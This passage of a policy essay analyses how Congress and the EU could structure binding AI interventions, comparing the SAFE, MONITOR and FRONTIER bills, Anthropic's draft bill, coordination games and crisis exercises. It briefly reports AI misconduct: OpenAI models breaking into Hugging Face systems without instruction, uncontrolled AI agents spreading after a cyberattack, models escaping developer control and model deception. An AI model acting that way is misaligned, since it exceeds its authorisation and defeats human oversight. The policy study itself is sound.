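Congress tried to give a fact-finder more influence in 1985. It passed a law that had the Comptroller General, the head of its own audit office, calculate the budget cuts needed to meet a deficit target, and required the president to order exactly those cuts. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that this role amounted to executing the law, which an officer removable by Congress may not do. An AI panel whose finding obliged the president to halt a developer would face a similar objection. The more binding the panel's findings are, the more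 likely it is that the president must be able to fire its members.

Congress has had more success with recommendations that are awkward to refuse. From 1990 an expert commission proposed which military bases to close, and the president had to accept or reject the whole list. An accepted list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it. Four rounds of closures went through this way, although hardly any member of Congress wanted to lose a base. An AI panel could likewise recommend a rung, and the president would have ten days to accept it or publish reasons for refusing. This would mainly discourage forbearance, because nobody could quietly ignore a warning.

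For decisions with legal force, Congress could choose between an agency with one head, a board and a panel of judges:

| Form | Speed | What the president can do to it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | Fast | Dismiss the head and usually install a temporary one | Only one person to pressure |
| Board | Slower | Dismiss members, but new ones need the Senate's consent | Cannot act without enough members |
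| Panel of federal judges | Fast, once officials apply | Nothing, as the judges serve for life | Cannot start a case itself |

A board gives Congress the most options. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists rules that the ruling appears to leave available, such as a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) and a supermajority vote. It also warns that these rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. Suppose a five-member AI board needed four votes to approve a takeover, and no more than three members could belong to one party. The president could fire the members who refused, but the board would then lack the four votes until the Senate confirmed replacements.

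The same rule also makes it easier for the government to hold back. A president who wanted to protect a developer from a halt order could fire two members and leave their seats empty. Congress could limit the damage by requiring the votes only for the top rungs and by adding the permits described earlier, which lapse unless officials renew them. Vacancies on the board would then halt the developer instead of preventing the government from acting.

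Judges offer stronger protection against overreach. Since 1978 a special court of ordinary federal judges has heard the government's requests for foreign intelligence surveillance in closed hearings with classified evidence. In an emergency, officials may start the surveillance first and apply within seven days. A similar court could approve custody of a model's weights, and *Slaughter* would not affect it because its judges already have life tenure. But the surveillance court has approved nearly all requests. Its defenders say that officials drop or rewrite weak ones beforehand, but the court usually hears only the government's side. A developer facing a takeover should have a lawyer with a security clearance at the hearing. Judges also can't order a halt that no official has requested, so a court would not prevent forbearance by officials.

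Congress could create a specialist court outside the regular judiciary, like the Tax Court, with technically trained judges to hear developers' appeals. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left open whether the president can fire the judges of such courts.

If a court struck down the officials' protection from removal but kept their powers, as in *Seila Law*, the president would gain control of a takeover power that Congress had meant for independent officials. Congress could prevent this with a clause that ends the custody and management powers if the protection is struck down. That would give a president who disliked the ladder a reason to challenge the protection, so the clause should probably leave the testing and halt rungs in place.

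### A regulator inside the European Commission

The EU has delegated more than the United States has. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, but the office is part of the European Commission and has no separate legal existence. Its staff answer to commissioners, and the Commission can reorganize it. The Commission is independent of national governments by treaty, and commissioners may not take instructions from any government. Changing that rule would need the agreement of every member state, so each has a veto, and Keefer and Stasavage argue that delegation is more credible when more actors hold vetoes. The AI Act is easier to change because that takes only ordinary EU legislation.

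The Act lets the Commission demand documents, examine a model through its interface or source code, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and EU courts can review them. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for using these powers on general-purpose models. The powers cover reporting, testing and much of the halt rung on the sample ladder, but not custody or control of management. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the area where an American takeover would most likely begin.

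Developers can believe that the EU will not escalate to the upper rungs, because the Commission has no power to seize them. The Commission's willingness to act is less certain, because its AI Office promotes European AI as well as regulating developers. Critics disliked the same double role in the US Atomic Energy Commission.

Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to a pure fact-finder. The government created it in 2023 inside a ministry, without a statute, and it has tested models by agreement with their developers. It has considerable technical skill, but a minister could close it, and its findings are not binding.

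### Legitimacy, capture, speed and evasion

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give power to officials whom voters can't remove. Legislators should be able to state the goal clearly, and public preferences about it should be fairly stable. The commitment problem should be real, experts should expect the agency's tools to work, and a community of outside experts should be able to check the agency. The officials should not make large choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

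Deciding whether a model gives real help towards a biological weapon passes most of these tests, but deciding whether the state should own OpenAI badly fails the last one. Brookings' *Challenges to independence* draws a similar line for the Federal Reserve, whose independence covers monetary policy but not its regulatory work, which is "more inherently political". The legitimacy objection is therefore a good reason to keep the top rungs with elected officials, but a weaker reason to oppose independent testing. Even an authority that only ran tests would be hard to hold accountable. Anyone can check a central bank's inflation figures each month, while ten years without an AI disaster might mean that the authority did well or that the danger was never great.

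Tucker's condition about outside experts raises the risk of capture. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or hope to. An authority whose staff come from a developer and return to it two years later may come to share the developer's views. Congress could require a waiting period before staff return to industry, and pay universities to examine the same models. It could also let competitors comment on findings, since they have the knowledge and don't want a rival excused. None of these measures would remove the problem, and Posen's argument suggests that developers would defend the authority when it resisted a takeover but abandon it when it proposed a halt.

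The objection that a board would be too slow is easier to answer. Boards can move quickly when their procedures allow it, as the Federal Reserve did when it rescued AIG. An AI board could keep one member on call with the power to order a short halt, which would lapse unless the full board confirmed it within a few days. Deliberation does more harm when the emergency is a theft in progress, so in that case the authority might reasonably approve custody after the fact.

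A president in a national security crisis might go around the authority by using export controls or a body such as the Super Intelligence Force. An exclusivity clause would give developers an argument in court, and the authority would make evasion easier to notice. Its members, unlike most specialists after the June letter, would have seen the evidence and could tell the public whether a departure was justified. Government lawyers would also find it hard to explain to a judge a published finding that no trigger had been met.

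The president would still control much of what the authority knew. Evidence that a foreign state had stolen a model would probably come from the intelligence agencies, which could withhold it to avoid a halt or release only the alarming parts to justify a seizure. Members would also need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and revokes. Congress could order the agencies to share everything relevant, as the 1946 Act did for its Joint Committee, and could let the authority report to the intelligence committees when it suspected that information was missing.

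## How binding are the proposals now before Congress?

The three main frontier AI bills in Congress would all leave the decision to stop a dangerous model with the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the June letter. The bills would give the department a stronger legal basis for acting and better evidence, but the final decision would still rest with a Secretary whom the president can direct and dismiss at will.

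### What the three bills would create

None of the three proposals is law. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed in July. She released a summary on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The table draws mainly on the comparison of the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

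| | SAFE | MONITOR | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rungs | Incident reports, federal safety standards, government evaluators inside companies | Independent evaluation, then approval before release | Independent evaluation, reports of incidents and near misses |
| What triggers them | Deploying a frontier model, even internally | Releasing an advanced model | The size of the model and of its developer (July version) |
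| Highest rung | Halt order | Refusal or halt order | Halt order |
| Trigger for the highest rung | "Serious and immediate danger", or an unacceptably dangerous release | A dangerous model | A dangerous model |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A new regulator in Commerce | A new regulator in Commerce |
| Start | Emergency halts almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | Once Commerce has set up the regulator | Main rules due within 180 days (July version) |

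A developer could presumably challenge a halt order under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges set aside unlawful or arbitrary federal agency decisions. That would be an improvement on June, because export law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from that Act. SAFE's sponsors also promise "due process", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

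None of the three is known to reach custody of weights, control of management or ownership. SAFE does reach the fifth rung of the sample ladder by placing officials inside companies, but as a routine measure rather than a response to disobedience. Other bills include the upper rungs, but without triggers. Sanders's June bill would take half the stock. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the inclusion of even nationalization among the options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence. The bill would only make nationalization a subject for study, so a government that wanted a company's weights would still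 have to improvise.

### SAFE's speed limit

SAFE's most original part deals with the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests frontier models, could make developers "specify" and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

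A limit on inputs would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors can count chips and meter electricity, but it would be loose because it ignores improvements in methods. Suppose that each year CAISI let a developer triple its training compute, and better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability. The developer's effective compute would grow sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years, when the limit seemed to allow ninefold. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem but would need tests that stay useful, and developers' tests have tended to stop being useful within months. The oversight requirement would be as hard to verify as the research-automation triggers discussed earlier.

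Even so, a speed limit has an advantage over a halt order because it applies before customers depend on a capability, so officials would have less reason to back down. Pressure to relax the limit would come from foreign competition instead. If a Chinese developer caught up, CAISI would probably face the same pressure that led Anthropic to withdraw its pause commitment.

### Eighteen months with only a halt order

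SAFE's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed SAFE on March 1, 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, less than five months before the next presidential inauguration, so developers would be relying on an administration that voters had not yet elected.

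Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would have very few lesser steps on the escalation ladder to take first. The Secretary would have no evaluators inside the companies and no federal safety standards to cite. Evidence of danger would have to come from voluntary tests, intelligence reports or a worried business partner, much as it did in June.

The trigger would not help much either. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the sponsors' November summary did not specify what evidence would show a "serious and immediate danger", and that a shutdown order is little use if nobody has tested how to carry it out. The word "immediate" could also exclude some of the worst cases, such as a foreign state stealing a model that it needs months to adapt.

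Some delay is defensible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law because the blueprint's main requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. SAFE's standards would need many of the same methods, and a standard that CAISI wrote in two months might be worse than none. But companies can report incidents and admit inspectors without those methods, so those duties could start much sooner.

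### MONITOR's gate

MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize what the Trump administration already does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists what outsiders still don't know about the administration's unpublished framework, including which models it covers and whether developers may also share a model with foreign governments. A statute would at least settle who needs approval and who grants it.

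An approval requirement, like the lapsing permits discussed earlier, keeps a model off the market if officials do nothing. This guards against a model reaching the market because of neglect or vacancies, though a regulator under pressure could still approve one it ought to refuse.

The same default makes overreach easier. An official could punish a disfavoured company by leaving its application undecided while approving a rival's, without issuing an order that a judge could examine. Congress could set a deadline for decisions, but if a missed deadline counted as approval, the default would no longer protect against forbearance. A better rule would require written reasons by the deadline and let the developer ask a court to compel an answer.

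The gate also comes rather late, because it applies only at release. A developer can use a model for months to write code and design its successor without releasing it, and a thief can copy the weights during that time. SAFE's evaluators would test models before internal use as well.

### FRONTIER's missing standards

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a dangerous model without first saying what it considered safe, which would leave developers almost as unsure as they were in June.

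The lower rungs are defined more precisely. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which explains the July version, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later substantial modifications. It sorts developers into tiers by how much they and their affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. The July text itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 people or $1 billion, figures that also appear in the state laws.

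The July version was much less careful about who would run the system. It relied on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that one line in the definitions section created the post, although its holder had to produce every required regulation within 180 days. Because the Secretary alone would fill the post, the president would also avoid a Senate hearing, and a compliant replacement could start quickly. According to Bureau of AI, the November revision adds an Office of AI Security, which may answer part of the complaint.

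Bureau of AI also reports that the revision would widen incident reporting to cover deception by models and would introduce civil penalties for near misses. The effect of those penalties would depend on what they punish. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days usually escapes punishment, and the authorities learn about hazards they would otherwise miss. Fining developers for concealing near misses would support that kind of reporting, but fining them for the near misses themselves would give them another reason to keep quiet, as in the earlier reporting game.

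MONITOR and FRONTIER both depend on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would evaluate the models. Schiff had called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The president can't dismiss a private evaluator, which offers some protection against White House pressure. It doesn't protect the evaluator against pressure from the developer, especially if the developer pays for the evaluation.

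### What the developers propose

Anthropic asked in June for a transparent statutory process, and by October it was circulating a confidential draft bill. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with Commerce would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, though an evaluator might still worry about being hired again. A judge in Washington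 would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

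This dispute depends mostly on the meaning of "imminent." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from 1% to 3%, and that such a pandemic would kill a million people. The model then adds 20,000 expected deaths a year, 400 times the bill's threshold of 50. Yet a judge might well find that no attack was imminent and let the company keep selling the model.

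In November Amodei published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He would also let the government block risky training runs, so officials could intervene before a model was finished. He does not support a general pause, but he suggests a delay of some 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor. The length of the delay would be easy to check, but somebody would have to decide which models are "much stronger", and a developer in a hurry would describe its new model as a modest improvement.

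OpenAI's June blueprint includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a condition on federal procurement. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that these form a sequence, since auditors cannot compare reports until somebody has agreed on how to measure the risks. The procurement condition would be the easiest part to enforce, because the government can always decline to buy. But the government can also easily use that power for other ends, as Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon showed.

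### Five tests

This section compares the proposals on five features that earlier commitments needed in order to hold. It includes Anthropic's October draft because that draft takes a different approach from the bills.

| Test | SAFE | MONITOR | Revised FRONTIER | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check the trigger? | Partly; they could check published standards, but "immediate danger" is a judgment | Partly; they could see whether a model has approval, but perhaps not why | Partly; size is checkable, danger is not | Partly; the draft counts the harm, but "imminent" is a judgment |
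| Is the decider insulated from the president? | No | No, though the evaluators are private | No, though the evaluators are private | Yes, a judge decides |
| Are other legal routes closed? | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | Apparently, for blocking a model |
| Is there an escape clause with a cost? | An emergency power, with no announced cost to officials | No sign of it | An emergency power (July version), with no announced cost | No sign of it |
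| Does failure to act have consequences? | Victims could sue the developer | The model stays off the market | Hardly any for officials | Evaluators must report, but nobody has to seek a halt |

None of the three bills passes the second test. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress could hardly fix this by protecting the Secretary or an Under Secretary from dismissal. It could instead leave the most severe orders to a court, as Anthropic suggests, or let independent evaluators publish their findings without the department's permission. Publication would not slow the government down, and would make it harder for a Secretary to ignore or invent a warning.

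The third test may matter most to developers. Neither Jacobs's announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions an exclusivity clause. Unless the final texts add one, Commerce could fail to meet SAFE's emergency standard and still send an export control letter the next day. LawAI, a legal research organization, argues that even if the June controls were justified, improvising them without due process showed the need for legislation. A statute that still allowed improvised controls would address only part of that problem.

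SAFE has the best remedy for government inaction after harm has occurred. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Victims could sue without permission from Commerce, so a company would face some consequences even if no official acted. But damages would be of little use after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or left few people to sue.

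Anthropic's draft is strongest at restraining the government and weakest at ensuring that it acts, because a high threshold, a short list of dangers and a role for a judge all make a halt harder to obtain. The company had strong reason to want those protections after June. Public safety groups had equally strong reason to object, since they rely on the government's other promise, to stop a model when it becomes dangerous.

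### Capture, public standards and the case against a gate

David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg*. His suspicion has some basis, since large companies can afford auditors, lawyers and a three-month delay more easily than a new competitor, and several of their leaders have asked for controls on the pace of development.

A speed limit could also protect the incumbents. Suppose one developer's models are twice as capable as another's on some measure, and the law lets each company at most double its capability every year. If the leader grows at the limit, the follower can never catch up. Congress could let followers close the gap by applying the limit only above a fixed level of capability. The size thresholds in FRONTIER also spare most small companies. SAFE's liability rules would expose the richest developers to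 the largest claims, which fits poorly with the charge of capture. So Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine who gains from each clause, but it does not show that the whole effort serves the incumbents.

Civil society groups also fear capture but draw the opposite conclusion. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others asked for binding safety standards set by government rather than companies, compulsory independent audits, and no federal ceiling on state laws. SAFE comes closest to meeting these demands, while FRONTIER would fail the first, on who sets the standards.

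Some critics reject any federal gate, and Thierer's warning about political misuse applies to such a gate. The secret framework gives that warning some support, but it also shows that a government can acquire something like a gate without a statute. The practical choice may therefore be between a gate that courts can examine and one they can't. An opponent of gates could accept that and still prefer the informal gate, because an administration can drop an informal practice more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

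### Passing a bill and keeping it

The halt rung has supporters in both parties. In July, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without instruction, a bipartisan group of House members proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The Republican senator John Kennedy prepared a "kill switch" bill in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

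The parties disagree over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Senate draft would have overridden them. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats considered it a nonstarter for that reason. All three current bills leave stronger state laws in place. Thierer says there will be no compromise without serious preemption, and limited Republican support suggests he may be right. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER, though Trahan says they are still talking.

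*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September and none had reached the floor. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will control the next Congress after what WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes as a "blue tidal wave". To enact a bill, they will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

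If a bill passes, the same obstacles will protect it from repeal, but a later government could weaken it without repealing it. SAFE depends on government evaluators, so Congress could cripple it by cutting CAISI's budget. MONITOR and FRONTIER would create a private verification industry with its own income and a strong interest in keeping the law in place. The industry's support would make them politically harder to weaken than SAFE, although it would be defending its fees as well as public safety.

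The decision not to override state law offers another kind of protection. In November, California officials recommended state safety standards, an emergency shutdown power and authority to cap the rate at which AI improves itself. Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect plans to work on these proposals with the legislature from January. If California enacted them, a later Congress that repealed SAFE would free developers only from federal control. To free them from California's control too, it would have to preempt state law, the issue the parties have so far failed to agree on.

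## Is a ladder worth having if a crisis can override it?

Congress could pass one of these bills and add the upper rungs, and a frightened government might still ignore the whole law. Posner and Vermeule expect something like that, and several past triggers did not hold. But even if every agreement breaks in a severe enough crisis, a ladder could affect who resists the breach, what officials do in the first few days, and how the state handles lesser incidents. It could also cause harm that a government without a ladder would avoid.

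### A line that everybody can see

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station is a "focal point" because people expect others to think of it, even though it has no special merit as a meeting place. Schelling thought that limits in war could work the same way. Armies can recognize "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, but for "some gas" they would have to agree on how much.

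*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats limits on rulers as a similar problem. Rulers respect a limit when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens manage to resist together.

Suppose a president takes custody of a developer's weights without meeting the ladder's conditions, and the seizure fails only if two groups both object: the other developers, and senators from the president's own party. A successful seizure costs each group 2, because it sets a precedent that either may regret. Objecting together costs each group 1. A group that objects alone suffers the seizure and also retaliation worth 3. With these invented numbers, each group faces the following payoffs:

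| | The other group objects | The other group stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| This group objects | −1 | −5 |
| This group stays silent | −2 | −2 |

If p is the chance that the other group objects, objecting is worth 4p − 5 on average. That is better than −2 only when p is above 75%.

Without a ladder, each group has its own idea of what counts as an abuse. Both may consider this seizure an abuse, yet each may see only a 60% chance that the other agrees. Then p can't be higher than 60%, so both stay silent. If the law forbids custody until a court has upheld a halt order, anyone can check whether a court has done so. Each group might then be 90% sure that the other sees a breach, which is enough for them to object together, and a president who expects them to object has little reason to attempt the seizure. The groups might still stay silent, because a group that expects silence from the other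 does best to stay silent too.

Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply similar reasoning to the officials who carry out orders. In their analysis, human rights laws can align what administrators expect of one another if everybody knows roughly what the laws require and knows that everybody else knows. An engineer whom the government orders to copy a company's weights is more likely to refuse if she expects her colleagues to refuse.

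A president can also divide the opposition by offering the other developers a contract worth 2 to them, which would cancel their loss from the seizure and leave them no reason to object. Cason and Mui (2014) studied this tactic in the laboratory in *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. In the simplest form of their game, described in *Coordinating Collective Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, a leader decides whether to take from two subordinates, who then decide simultaneously whether to challenge. Repeated play was far from enough to deter leaders, but letting the subordinates communicate was critical. A ladder might therefore work better if it made people talk, for instance by requiring officials to notify named committees before taking custody of anything.

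But nobody in that laboratory feared for their life. After a catastrophe, both groups might welcome the seizure, and then they would not object even if it crossed the clearest line. A clear line might still help later, when people were calmer and a court or a new Congress had to decide what to undo. Researchers could test whether danger has this effect by running the game with a precise rule and with a vague one, and adding a threat that the leader's seizure might avert.

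### The draft that is ready

A government in a hurry usually starts from something already written. In April 2008, five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, two Treasury officials drafted a plan called "Break the Glass" for the government to buy up to $500 billion of troubled mortgage assets. In September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for money to do much the same. By mid-October, however, he was using the money to buy shares in banks, which the plan had listed as an alternative. The plan strongly influenced the first request to Congress but had much less influence on what the Treasury finally did.

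AI companies seem to understand the value of having a draft ready before a crisis. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have been rehearsing the political aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or power. In October they thought regulation had no chance of passing yet, but they wanted to shape the policies leaders would turn to after such an event. Many insiders expected one within six to twelve months, though OpenAI said it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. If Congress has no ladder when a catastrophe happens, the most polished draft available may be one the companies wrote.

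A plan made in advance can also be wrong. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for COVID-19 spreading without symptoms. South Korea did better with a narrower preparation. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first commercial COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020. The law gave officials a procedure without assuming which disease would come. This suggests that a ladder's defaults should likewise cover who decides and how fast, and depend less on a forecast of the danger.

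The strength of the default effect is uncertain, because people remember the plans that governments used and forget the others. A fairer test would be to collect the plans that existed before many disasters and check how much of each plan survived in the first official response and in the final one.

### What a government cannot improvise

Mengesha and colleagues also asked which capabilities a government could use in time during a crisis without having prepared them. They chose scenarios that differed as much as possible within each of four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that an unprepared capability would not be usable in time. Existing institutions could absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis, but they were much less ready for the other two classes.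 The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and call the results illustrative.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 were ready would be only 28%.

A ladder gives Congress a reason to fund, before a crisis, the staff and other capacity needed to carry out each step. The government is already short of technical staff. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits sell their investments. Mahmood proposes a part-time reserve of technologists and wants Congress to authorize CAISI in law, partly to protect its work from political turnover.

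One objection is that Congress could fund all of this without enacting any takeover triggers. Preparation can also weaken the promise of restraint by making a seized model easier to run. The pilot offers a partial answer, because the capabilities that only the worst scenarios required were all forms of containment, such as cutting off a model's computing power or stopping its deployment. If a fuller study confirmed that, a government could prepare for the worst cases without preparing to run an AI company.

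### The incidents in between

Most AI incidents will not frighten a government into breaking its own laws. Curi describes a hacker, allegedly from China, who used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. That is serious, but no president would seize a company over it. In such cases officials would probably follow the ladder because that would be easiest.

A ladder can be worth having for moderate incidents even if it fails in a severe crisis. Suppose there are 20 moderate incidents for every severe crisis, that a ladder prevents one unit of harm in each incident, and that a wrongful takeover would do 1,000 units of harm. A ladder that has no effect in the severe crisis still prevents 20 units of harm, so it does more harm than good only if it raises the chance of a wrongful takeover by more than two percentage points.

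A sceptic could accept those figures and argue for enacting only the lower rungs, which would secure the 20 without the risk. But a government that had used up the legal rungs would have to improvise the rest, and people would have no agreed line to judge it by. The choice depends on whether writing down the upper rungs makes a wrongful takeover more or less likely, and a change of two percentage points is too small to detect from a handful of historical cases. It will be easier to learn how many moderate incidents occur, because several states now require developers to report them.

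### What players did in crisis exercises

RAND has run a series of exercises in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, each lasting about two hours, with a mix of current and former officials and analysts as players. The players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they found out that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

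The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war, but if the agents were acting alone, they wanted rapid cooperation with China. They could not easily do both. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. Officials could take those measures at once if the trigger were based on the harm or the spread of a model, but having to name the culprit first could delay the whole response. The players also wanted a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis, and thought the United States had not done the work to produce one.

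*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises that RAND Europe and its partners ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed its developer. Without clear triggers, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. One of their priorities afterwards was "pre-agreed escalation thresholds".

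The European exercises also exposed two problems that a threshold would not solve. To act against FlowGPT's developer, the government had to admit a failure and damage a company it had funded. Any government that takes equity stakes in AI developers risks the same conflict. In the second half, a rival model with equal abilities and few safeguards was released with open weights, so anyone could download it. The government then lost the leverage it had held over a single company. The same would happen with most steps on the sample ladder.

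Agreeing on where to put the thresholds may be harder than agreeing to have them. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of a game, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The players' recommendations depended partly on what they thought the thresholds for escalation and deterrence were. FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes a NATO exercise where coordination was also a problem. An observer there noted that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other".

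One series of games gives the sceptic some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI, and then that an American company claimed to have built it and wanted government support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. Others in the same room, who were more worried about safety, were willing to give up some of that advantage for an understanding with China. So urgency pushed some players, those who believed they were in a race, towards overriding procedure.

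These exercises show that officials want a plan, but that is limited evidence that having one would help. People in a confusing situation nearly always wish they had prepared, and none of the four Los Angeles runs gave players a finished plan to follow or ignore. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players ready-made playbooks to criticize. Giving a ladder to a randomly chosen half of the groups would be more informative, because it would show whether those groups act faster than the others and whether they stay within the ladder's limits when the scenario gets worse.

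Such an experiment would need many groups. With only ten runs, as in the virus series, four of the five groups with a ladder might respect a limit on seizures, compared with two of the five without one. Even if the ladder had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

### A loaded weapon

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an American citizen who had stayed in an area from which the army had excluded everyone of Japanese ancestry. Justice Jackson, who later wrote the three-category opinion in the steel case, dissented. He warned that although a bad military order seldom outlasts the emergency, a court that approves one creates a lasting principle, which "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any authority with a plausible claim of urgent need. A year earlier, the Court had upheld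 a curfew and insisted that it was deciding nothing more. In *Korematsu*, the majority relied on that decision to justify removing people from their homes.

Critics of a ladder can similarly argue that a statute describing how to take over an AI company would still be available to presidents its drafters never imagined, and that each use of a lower rung might become an argument for a higher one. Jackson's own opinion in the steel case adds to the worry, because it gives a seizure that Congress has authorized the strongest legal position.

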